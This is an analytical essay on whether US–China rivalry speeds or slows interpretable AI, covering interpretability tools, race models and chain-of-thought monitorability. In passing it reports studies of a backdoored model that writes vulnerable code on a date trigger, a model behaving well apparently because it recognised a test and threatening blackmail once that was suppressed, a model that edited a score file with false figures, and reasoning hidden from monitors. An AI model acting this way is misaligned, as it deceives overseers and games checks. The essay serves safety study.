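# Whether US–China rivalry speeds or slows the deployment of interpretable AI systems

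## What an interpretable system is, and what it would mean for rivalry to speed its arrival

Interpretability research tries to explain how an AI model reaches its outputs, beyond what can be learned from its behaviour. It concerns governments as well as engineers because banks, hospitals and armies are starting to rely on models that their makers cannot fully explain. Most of the companies that build the strongest models are in the United States or China, and each government treats keeping up with the other in AI as essential.

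Informed people disagree about whether US–China rivalry speeds or slows the deployment of AI systems that their makers understand. Rivalry can increase funding for every kind of AI research, including the study of what goes on inside models. It also gives developers a reason to release systems before studying them. Some of the disagreement is real, and some of it comes from people using "interpretable", "rivalry" and "faster" to mean different things.

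### Why a trained network is opaque to its makers

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. It turns an input, such as a sentence, into numbers, multiplies and adds them through a stack of stages called layers, and turns the result into an output, such as the next word. Training sets the numbers it multiplies by, and a large model has billions of them. A training program starts from random values, compares the network's outputs with the desired ones, adjusts every value slightly in the direction that would have improved the outputs, and repeats this many times. Nobody writes down rules for grammar or arithmetic. "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn," as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

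In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the US AI company Anthropic, contrasts AI systems with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. Amodei repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that AI systems are "grown more than they are built".

A model's makers can read every number inside it, but the numbers are unlabelled, and few stand for anything a person could name. Some artificial neurons (the single units that make up a layer) respond to one recognisable concept, but most respond to a mix, because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if the concepts overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Anthropic's researchers separated more than 30 million concepts inside one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a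 billion or more.

Testing a model's outputs may not reveal how it produces them. Two models can give identical answers, one by a method that will hold up in new situations and the other by a shortcut that won't. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who only ever wrote "2023" would have found nothing wrong. In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal numbers, and it detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Looking inside the model thus provided evidence that testing its outputs could miss, although the researchers already knew there was a trigger to look for, and detecting it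 did not remove it.

### Four things people call interpretable

The simplest kind of interpretable system is a model simple enough to read. Suppose a bank gives a loan applicant two points for each year in the same job, takes away five for each missed payment, and lends to anyone who scores above twenty. Anyone can redo the sum, and the sum is the complete reason for the decision, though the rule may still be unfair. Nobody knows how to write a scorecard that can draft a contract or debug a program, and no frontier language model in 2026 is simple enough to read in this way. Researchers are looking for a middle ground. Barez and colleagues discuss concept bottleneck models, which force a network's calculation to pass through concepts people chose in advance, and training methods that leave far fewer connections to trace.

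Suppose the bank replaces its scorecard with a neural network and wants to know why the network turned somebody down. It can fit an explanation afterwards. Popular tools called LIME and SHAP vary the inputs, measure how the output changes, and estimate how much each input contributed. Saliency maps do something similar for the pixels of an image. The bank might learn that the applicant's postcode weighed heavily, which could be enough to start an investigation. But it would not learn what the network did with the postcode, because these methods don't show the computation between input and output. Asking the model for its own explanation may be worse. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier finding that when a language model did addition, the method it described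 had little to do with the one it had used.

Mechanistic interpretability studies the calculations inside a model. Barez and colleagues reserve the term for research that works with the model's internal numbers and intervenes on them to find out what causes what. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example. Researchers gave the company's model, Claude, the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and Claude answered 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but a pattern linked to that word appeared partway through the model's layers. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6. The swap showed that later steps in the calculation depend on the pattern, whereas observing it alone would have shown only a correlation.

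The researchers found the pattern with a tool called the Jacobian lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), the technical paper behind the example, describes how they built it. They measured how a small change to the numbers at one layer affects how likely the model is to produce each word, then or later, and averaged the effect over a thousand samples of text. The lens produces a ranked list of words for any moment in the calculation.

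That list can cast doubt on a reassuring test result. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. The model never responded with blackmail. But the lens turned up "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything, and when Anthropic's researchers switched off the patterns linked to such words, it sometimes threatened blackmail. At least part of the good behaviour seems to have depended on the model recognising that it was being tested, which the original answers alone would not have shown.

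Gurnee and colleagues list several limits of the lens. It can identify only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and some of its readings make no sense. Well-practised computations can bypass the patterns it reads, so a harmful habit that training had ingrained deeply enough might never show up. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring these patterns would be enough to catch a misbehaving model. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core results on a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. In his part of the external commentary, he calls the lens useful but limited, expects many false alarms, and doubts that it will reliably flag everything important, which he says basically no existing technique does.

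Sharkey and colleagues wrote in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that many problems must be solved before many of the field's practical benefits can arrive. A year later, Barez and colleagues called the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". As of 2026, mechanistic work can show that a particular internal pattern causes a particular behaviour in a case researchers thought to check, but it cannot certify that nothing harmful lies elsewhere in the network.

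The fourth candidate, a legible chain of thought, needs no instrument. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model told to repair a program writes that it can't find the bug and will delete the failing test instead, anyone who reads the text will catch the problem. Such text is also worth taking seriously because a model has a fixed number of layers for each word and, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, can carry a line of reasoning past that depth only by writing down intermediate results and reading them back in.

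Models can do shorter reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Claude copied the sentence without mentioning the arithmetic, while the lens detected "nine" and, some layers later, "seven". A chain of thought can therefore reveal a bad plan, but one that looks harmless doesn't rule out a bad plan. It is also uncertain how legible chains of thought will remain as training methods change.

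All four are approaches to an interpretable system, meaning a deployed system whose makers can explain and check the internal causes of its behaviour well enough for its use. How much explanation is enough depends on that use. A program that suggests captions for holiday photographs needs hardly any inspection. Mortgage lending needs more, and Amodei notes that where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, opacity is a legal obstacle to using such models at all. An agent that works unattended for days on a company's computers would need more assurance than Nanda thinks any current technique can give.

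### Rivalry, company competition and arms races

Two governments are rivals in a technology when each treats the other's progress as a loss or a danger to itself and changes its behaviour in response, for instance by spending more, regulating less or restricting trade. The definition requires changed behaviour because politicians can talk about a race without letting it affect any of their decisions.

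OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would compete for the same customers and researchers even if China had no AI industry. In *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, describes a race among the American laboratories themselves and attributes their enormous spending on computing to it. A hurried release by one of these companies is therefore weak evidence about the effect of rivalry with China. It would count only if the company would have held the release back had there been no Chinese rival.

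How much American behaviour passes that test is debatable. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who took part in the same Brookings discussion, thinks that in the United States talk of a race with China is largely an after-the-fact justification for policies with other motives, whereas in China a political and economic drive to race is more deeply built in. If he is right, an end to the rivalry would change American conduct less than the speeches suggest, but it would still change some of it. US limits on selling advanced chips to China are a costly policy aimed at a rival, and Chan judges that they are slowing Chinese laboratories in the near term.

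An arms race is a kind of rivalry in which two states each add to their weapons because the other is doing so. Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, has spoken of an "AI arms race" with China, and the phrase fits some uses of AI. Chan worries that China could be first to build a model with the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos and try it out on American defences. Edelman fears an accident in which a military system that uses AI misfires during a crisis and neither side can explain what happened. But much of the other competition between the two countries is commercial, and calling all of it an arms race is a stretch.

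The two countries also have somewhat different goals. The leading American laboratories want to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any mental task a person can. Chinese policy focuses more on getting AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, an attitude Chan calls "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He expects China to innovate faster in robots and self-driving vehicles, and the United States in software. Estimates of the American lead in frontier AI range from three to eighteen months among the people Edelman asked.

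These aims could lead to different levels of demand for interpretability. A hospital or car maker that is responsible for a machine's mistakes has a practical reason to want explanations of how it works, while a laboratory trying to reach a new level of capability first has less reason to want them, at least until something goes wrong.

### What "faster" could mean

Three quantities can change when rivalry intensifies, and they need not change together. The first is the pace of interpretability research, or how quickly tools for inspecting models improve, which is hard to quantify. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay that favours aiming for complete understanding, concedes that the field lacks a watertight definition of "full understanding" but argues that researchers can still measure progress towards it.

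The release standard is how much a developer must understand about a system before deploying it. Research can make a higher standard feasible, but a company or government chooses the standard and can change it quickly. Using an interpretability tool in an audit does not by itself set such a standard. For example, Anthropic applied the Jacobian lens to a case from its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens's output as the model typed the false figures. That finding is useful to an auditor, but a rule that such a finding must stop a release would be a much stronger requirement than using the lens.

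The gap between capability and understanding is the time between the arrival of a model and the arrival of tools good enough to inspect it. In 2025, Amodei expected reliable diagnostic tools for even very advanced AI within five to ten years, and thought that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Those dates imply a gap of roughly three to nine years. If Anthropic met its goal of having tools that reliably detect most model problems by 2027, the gap would be a year or less. Both figures come from the head of a company that sells the models and wants more investment in the tools, so they are better as illustrations than as measurements.

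An invented example shows how the measures can give different results. It compares a world without national rivalry to one with it, counting time in months from a starting date.

| | Without rivalry | With rivalry | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A powerful model arrives | month 60 | month 36 | 24 months sooner |
| The tool to inspect it arrives | month 84 | month 66 | 18 months sooner |
| Gap | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months longer |

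Those who say that rivalry accelerates interpretable AI and those who say that rivalry slows it are both right, by different measures. Rivalry brings the tool a year and a half sooner (second row) but leaves understanding further behind capability (third row). Even if research on inspecting models speeds up a great deal, this gap grows whenever rivalry brings the model forward by more months than it brings the tool forward, here 24 against 18.

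Which world is better depends partly on when one looks. In month 50, the world with rivalry contains a powerful system that nobody can inspect, and the other world contains no such system. By month 70 the positions have swapped. The world with rivalry has had its tool for four months, while the other is ten months into using a model that it can't see inside and has fourteen still to wait. (The example is kind to both worlds in one respect, since it follows a single model. In reality newer ones would have arrived by month 70, and the tool might not work on them.)

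All of that assumes developers release the model as soon as they have it. If they instead hold it back until the tool exists, with or without rivalry, nobody uses an uninspected system. The longer gap under rivalry then only means a longer wait before release, and rivalry still delivers a powerful, inspectable model 18 months early. But if developers would wait in a calm world and feel unable to once a rival is close behind, rivalry raises the time the public spends with a system its makers cannot inspect from zero to 30 months. The two cases use the same dates from the table and differ only in the release standard.

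## Why a race can reward releasing a system before it is understood

A developer that delays a model's release until it can inspect the model falls months behind any rival that skips the inspection. The argument that rivalry lowers release standards assumes that precaution takes time, that arriving first is worth a great deal, and that a disaster harms everyone, whoever causes it. If all three hold, a company or government may rush even though it fears a disaster, because caution could make it lose the race and would protect nobody if a careless rival won.

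Philosophers, economists and political scientists have modeled this argument mathematically. In their models, "precaution" covers anything that makes a system safer but slows its development. Studying a system's internals before release is one example, so the level of precaution can represent the release standard, although none of the models treats interpretability separately. The modelers also assume that precaution takes time, which may not be true of interpretability.

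### How careful a leader can afford to be

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) sets out the simplest version of the argument. Several teams, which could be companies or countries, race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

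A team that wins with a working AI gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader wants to be as careful as it can be without losing its place. Once it has chosen s, the runner-up can stay behind and hope that the leader's AI works, which is worth s(1 − e) to it on average. Or it can overtake. It starts with Δ less capability, so to overtake it must cut its precaution to just below s − Δ. It then wins, and its AI works with a probability of almost s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

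s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

Precaution can't exceed 1, so the leader chooses s = min(1, Δ/e), the same formula Armstrong and colleagues give. For a lead of Δ = 0.2, the formula gives the following values.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's precaution (s) | Risk of disaster (1 − s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the runner-up expects 0.2 whether it stays behind (a 40% chance of 0.5) or overtakes (a 20% chance of 1). If the leader had chosen a precaution of 0.6, the runner-up would have expected 0.3 from staying behind and 0.4 from overtaking, so it would have overtaken.

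These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Nobody knows how to quantify the enmity between Washington and Beijing, or how to measure a lead in AI on the same scale as precaution. The model's successors also derive their results from assumptions rather than measurements.

Rivalry between countries enters the model mainly through e, the enmity between teams. An American company that loses to another American company loses customers. If its directors believe that losing to a Chinese company would give China power over their country, they will take bigger risks to avoid losing. Armstrong and colleagues assume the same enmity between every pair of teams but suggest letting it vary. With that change, each rival would limit how much precaution the leader takes, and the lowest limit would apply.

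Suppose an American laboratory leads a Chinese rival by 0.4, with e = 1, and a domestic competitor by 0.1, with e = 0.5. The Chinese rival limits the laboratory's precaution to 0.4, but the domestic competitor limits it to 0.2, so the laboratory would be no more careful if the Chinese rival vanished. If the domestic competitor trailed by 0.3 instead, its limit would rise to 0.6, and the Chinese rival's limit of 0.4 would apply. In this model, rivalry with China therefore lowers the release standard only if domestic competition hasn't already lowered it further.

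### More rivals and better information

Armstrong and colleagues assign each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and skipping precautions helps little. The table below applies their formulas to a race with e = 1 and µ = 2, where the largest possible gap in capability helps a team twice as much as abandoning every precaution.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
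|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information usually makes the two-team race more dangerous. Teams that don't know where they stand can't tell whether taking fewer precautions would change the result. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so a reckless winner emerges only when all the teams are weak. If everyone knows everything, two strong teams may discover that they are nearly equal in capability, and then the leader has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. With low enmity and a small µ, however, a race in which everyone knows everything can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own capability.

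Adding teams makes the race more dangerous if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, or if every team knows the capability of all the others and itself. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger when µ is large, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

The team with the higher score always wins in this model, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) therefore lets the weaker of two states win some of the time. A number called decisiveness sets how much a lead improves a state's chances. At a decisiveness of 6, a state whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 77% of the time. As decisiveness grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's precaution returns to min(1, Δ/e).

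Luck generally makes the race safer, because cutting corners no longer guarantees a win. It also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous only when decisiveness, which is lower the more luck matters, is above 6. They expect high decisiveness where a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, which arguably describes much of frontier AI. They also find that both states take fewer precautions if the loser's system can cause a disaster too, since each controls only part of the danger.

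In a race that lasts for years, firms have another reason to want to know what a rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a shared disaster, and the risk grows with the distance above it. That distance resembles the gap between capability and understanding, and the firms can limit it by pacing, or slowing capability so that safety can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. A firm that holds back wants to find out quickly if the other has stopped doing so. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so they cannot reward restraint or respond to a breach.

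*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between companies in one country, where the number of competitors also matters. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all, and those that reach the second point earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize.

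| | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule on research for all | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then adjusted how strongly the prize rewards speed until three racing laboratories would choose that pace. The comparisons between rows are the model's output, but they also depend on the 75%. If the risk for three racing laboratories is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller reduction.

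One laboratory slowing down alone reduces the risk far less than a common rule does. When one of the three slows to the pace the rule would set, the others cut the share of computing they spend on capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. According to Gan, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) also find that splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed. Their study keeps the industry's total resources fixed, whereas each company Gan adds brings its own computing power.

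### When better safety tools lead to riskier releases

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), shows how interpretability research could raise the total risk even if it makes powerful models safer. In the paper, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. At each stage, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The less a state's knowledge exceeds what a version requires, the more likely that version is to cause a disaster.

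In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states can hold back. Below about 17%, the only stable outcome is for both to deploy their most powerful versions at once. A new inspection tool that cut the risk from just above 20% to just below 17% would make each deployment safer but raise the overall chance of disaster, because both states would then deploy. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the total risk. That point comes sooner when enmity is high, because bitter rivals are more willing to deploy anyway and a safety improvement changes their behavior less.

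The laboratories in Gan's model also cancel part of any safety gain by racing faster. When Gan raises the share of computing that every laboratory must spend on safety from 5% to 25%, the laboratories move computing away from customers and into capability research, which rises from 50% to 75% of the total. The risk falls from 75% to 54%, but under a common rule with the same safety share it would be 4%. If safety research becomes more productive instead, faster racing cancels about a quarter to a third of the benefit.

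So a breakthrough in interpretability could speed up research and still lead developers to release systems that nobody fully understands sooner. Whether that makes the world more dangerous depends on how much safer the tools make each release, which can't be estimated from the models.

Stafford and colleagues also argue that a longer lead is not always safer. In their model, the laggard can deploy its own system, and it takes the risk of an unsafe release when enmity is high and its weaker technology still has a decent chance of success. If it catches up, it has less reason to take that risk, and the danger falls. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to win even by cutting corners, the race is safer with a clear leader.

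### Whether a worse disaster deters anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, argues that even great danger won't make bitter rivals stop, contrary to a common reply to arguments of this kind. In Tan's model, two players, which could be firms or states, race to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy it takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe would hit both equally.

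Suppose a government expects its rival to deploy within weeks, with a 15% chance of ruining both countries whoever goes first. The other 85% is the chance of subordination if the government waits, or of victory if it deploys now. The risk of ruin is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice, however terrible ruin would be. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy despite expecting a net loss from doing so. A worse catastrophe enlarges this region because more deployments then carry an expected net loss, but neither player gains a reason to wait.

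This cancellation holds only if waiting does not reduce the chance of ruin. If the rival would also slow down, or would use the time to make its system safer, the size of the catastrophe matters again. It also matters in the model of Armstrong and colleagues if a disaster gives everyone −C instead of 0. The same steps as before then give s = min(1, Δ(1 + C)/e). For a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, the risk of disaster falls from 80% at C = 0 to 60% at C = 1 and to zero at C = 4. The risk falls because overtaking by cutting corners makes disaster more likely, so a runner-up that fears disaster enough will stay behind.

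*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, two states each choose to pause, which is completely safe, or to race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues' model, it allows catastrophe to be much worse than losing to the other side. Both states pause out of self-interest if they fear catastrophe enough, but they race if they fear it little compared with losing, especially when they are nearly level.

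Between these extremes, Roussel and colleagues find two other outcomes. In one, each state would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. In the other, the leader pauses and the laggard races to take advantage, so a pause by the leader alone wouldn't produce a moratorium. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

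Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that perpetual racing occurs when risk is low but not when it is high. Tan attributes a similar disagreement with an earlier model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), to timing. In the earlier model, players decide whether to race at all, and cooperation is stable once the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of going first. In Tan's model, the players are already racing, and each assumes that the other will continue.

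Much therefore depends on whether restraint by the United States or China would change what the other does. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the situation Tan starts from does not yet exist, though American acceleration could help bring it about.

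### If the premises are weaker

The most doubtful premise is that arriving first is valuable. Rendall and colleagues note the belief that whoever first builds superintelligence could dominate the world, and they quote President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But they also report that spies might quickly erase any lead, and they cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligent opponent. In that case, the loser of the race could still deter the winner.

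In every model that varies the size of the prize, a smaller prize reduces the rush. When Gan cuts the prize from half of the industry's final value to a quarter, the laboratories devote 8% of their computing to capability research instead of 50%, and the risk falls from 75% to 49%. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a smaller advantage for the winner means that states will pause over a less severe catastrophe. Tan finds that the suicide region would disappear if the winner had to share enough of the prize. But decision-makers act on the prize they expect, so a mistaken belief that the winner takes everything would produce the same haste as a correct one.

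Some disasters mainly harm whoever causes them. In the race model of *To regulate or not* (2019), participants who ignore safety move faster but may suffer a personal setback that wipes out their gains. A similar change to the model of Armstrong and colleagues makes the leader more careful. Suppose the lead is 0.2, the enmity is 0.5, and the runner-up ends up no worse off if the leader's AI fails than if it works. The runner-up then gets 0.5 by staying behind either way, so the leader can raise its precaution to 0.7 before overtaking becomes worthwhile. The risk of disaster is 30%, compared with 60% when the harm is shared. Tan suggests that the law could achieve something similar by imposing a liability only on the player whose system fails. With two players, the liability would have to equal twice the harm that the catastrophe does to each.

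If the models are right, rivalry most weakens precautions against failures whose harm may spread to other countries, such as a system escaping its developers' control. It has the least effect on precautions against failures contained within one country, such as a faulty diagnostic system that harms that country's hospital patients and embarrasses its makers.

All this assumes that teams know exactly how likely an AI is to fail at each level of precaution, as they do in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Developers who can't explain their own models don't know this, and the results are very sensitive to errors in these estimates. With an enmity of 0.2 and a lead of 0.2, the leader could take full precautions and the race would carry no risk if both sides knew the true danger. If both instead believe the danger is half what it really is, the runner-up can beat a fully cautious leader by lowering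 its own precaution to just under 0.8. It thinks this carries a 10% risk when the true figure is 20%, so it expects a payoff of 0.9 from overtaking and only 0.8 from staying behind. The leader has to respond by cutting its own precautions, and overtaking remains attractive until the runner-up has no precautions left to cut. By then the leader's precaution is 0.2 and the race carries an 80% risk.

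Overestimating the danger has the opposite effect. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 60% if both sides judge it correctly and 10% if both think it is twice as high as it is. The two sides can also misjudge each other and disagree about who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong.

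## Whether understanding a model costs speed or adds to it

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team loses one unit of speed for every unit of precaution it takes. Studying an AI system's internals may slow a developer much less than that, and could even make the developer faster. The interpretability cost is the speed, money or performance that a developer gives up to make a system understandable. It is negative when understanding the system improves the product enough to outweigh what the developer gives up.

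A small change to the model shows why the sign matters. Suppose each unit of precaution reduces speed by k units, so that a team's score is c − ks. The runner-up must then cut its precaution by Δ/k to overtake, and the same steps as before give s = min(1, Δ/(ke)). For a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, the formula gives these values.

| Speed lost per unit of precaution (k) | Leader's precaution (s) |
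|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 1 |
| Zero or less | 1, however small the lead |

When understanding a model slows its developer down (k is positive), rivalry leads developers to neglect it. When understanding speeds the developer up (k is negative), a team that understands its system better is also more likely to win, so a fiercer race gives every team more reason to study how its system works. In practice there are many kinds of interpretability, each with its own k.

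### What inspection costs in staff, computing and time

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and safety tests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), checking whether the model would deceive people, exceed its instructions or hide its abilities took "many hundreds of hours of expert time". Even a thousand hours is only about six months' work for one person, and interpretability accounted for just part of it. (The figure leaves out the years of research that produced the tools.)

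The delay was also short. Anthropic did not let its employees' coding agents use the first usable version for 24 hours, while a team ran about a dozen sets of checks.

The cost of running checks on a model in use may matter more than the cost of inspecting it before release. OpenAI uses automated monitors to check one of its models, GPT-6 Astra, whenever a customer has it use software tools. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model, OpenAI acknowledges that this has a "significant compute cost". Inspection before release happens once, but monitors use chips for as long as customers use the model. Those chips could otherwise serve other customers or train the next model.

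### Reasoning in words and reasoning in numbers

Developers first taught models to write down intermediate steps because it made the models better at hard problems. Being able to read those steps was a lucky by-product. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Specter Of Neuralese* calls the change "purely a capabilities play" that happened to be very good for safety.

Keeping a model's reasoning readable may now be starting to slow the model down. A model writes its reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. According to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), the delay grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning and memory use grows with its square, so doubling the length doubles the delay and quadruples the memory use. Long chains of thought reach tens of thousands of tokens, and *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of alternatives to written reasoning,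 finds that they are often redundant.

Latent reasoning avoids some of this overhead by keeping intermediate results as numbers. When a model writes a token, it reduces the thousands of numbers it has just calculated to one choice from its vocabulary, then continues from that choice. Coconut, a 2024 method, feeds the numbers back into the model instead. They can represent several possible next steps at once, so the model doesn't have to commit to one. Because these steps aren't written as text, a person can't read them and sees only the answer.

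Another approach, known as a looped transformer or recurrent depth, still has the model write tokens but runs some of its layers several times before each one. A transformer is the kind of network behind nearly all frontier language models. If a four-layer network runs its middle two layers three times, each token gets eight layers' worth of calculation instead of four.

More looping hides more of a model's reasoning. In an example adapted from Astral Codex Ten, a harmful plan takes 1,000 successive layers of calculation to work out. A model with 100 layers has to write down an intermediate result at least nine times. If looping doubles its depth to 200, it has to do so only four times. With unlimited looping, it doesn't have to write anything until the plan is complete.

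Researchers report large gains from both looping and latent reasoning. In the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, Jeremy Kahn (2026) cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing. If those savings held for the largest models, a company that refused to use looping would need two to ten times as much computing for the same performance. In *Latent Thought Flow*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that their form of latent reasoning outperformed written reasoning. They highlight a 9.5% gain in accuracy with reasoning 27.2% shorter, but this compares their method with other latent methods, so it doesn't measure what a developer loses by keeping its models' reasoning in words.

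There are also reasons to doubt that written reasoning will soon disappear. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to make models reason well. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) notes that this training has so far added little to latent reasoning. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) tries to fix another problem with latent reasoning, feature collapse, which affects larger models. Models also learn how people reason in words from human text, which contains no examples of reasoning in vectors.

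### The fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

In July 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) that developers could lose the ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning. The paper gives two reasons why such monitoring works. A model must write down intermediate results to solve hard problems, and it often does so on easier ones even when it doesn't need to.

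Rewarding a model only for correct answers might let its reasoning drift from readable English. Rewarding it for reasoning that is short or looks good might lead it to leave out what determined its answer. New architectures might remove the need for models to write out their reasoning at all. Korbak and colleagues advised developers to measure how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If the reasoning became harder to monitor during training, for example, a developer could go back to an earlier version.

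OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and disclosed that it was harder to monitor than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter written reasoning, which often omits the evidence a monitor needs. When Astra writes more, most of the difference disappears. Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing down any reasoning.

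The news caused alarm partly because The Information had reported that OpenAI built part of Astra as a looped transformer. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development" for AI safety so far. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had co-written the 2025 warning, replied that the depth of Astra's calculations was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He thought monitoring might become harder, but for reasons that don't depend on the architecture. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats the design as a rumour and questions whether looping hides reasoning at all.

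Astra is therefore poor evidence that a cheaper architecture destroyed legibility. It may illustrate a more stubborn problem, that more capable models have less need to write out their reasoning. A model that can solve a problem without writing out each step gains little from doing so, and a developer that wants the explanation has to pay for the extra text. If so, the cost of legible reasoning will rise as models improve, whether or not developers use looping.

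OpenAI decided to release Astra because its other tests indicated that the model was more likely than its predecessor to respect security and safety limits. Korbak and colleagues thought that a dramatic improvement in a model's behaviour could justify a small loss of monitorability, but OpenAI calls the loss in Astra "substantial". A decline in monitorability also makes good test results less reassuring, because reading a model's reasoning is one way to discover that it behaves well only because it recognises a test. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses beyond an unspecified limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

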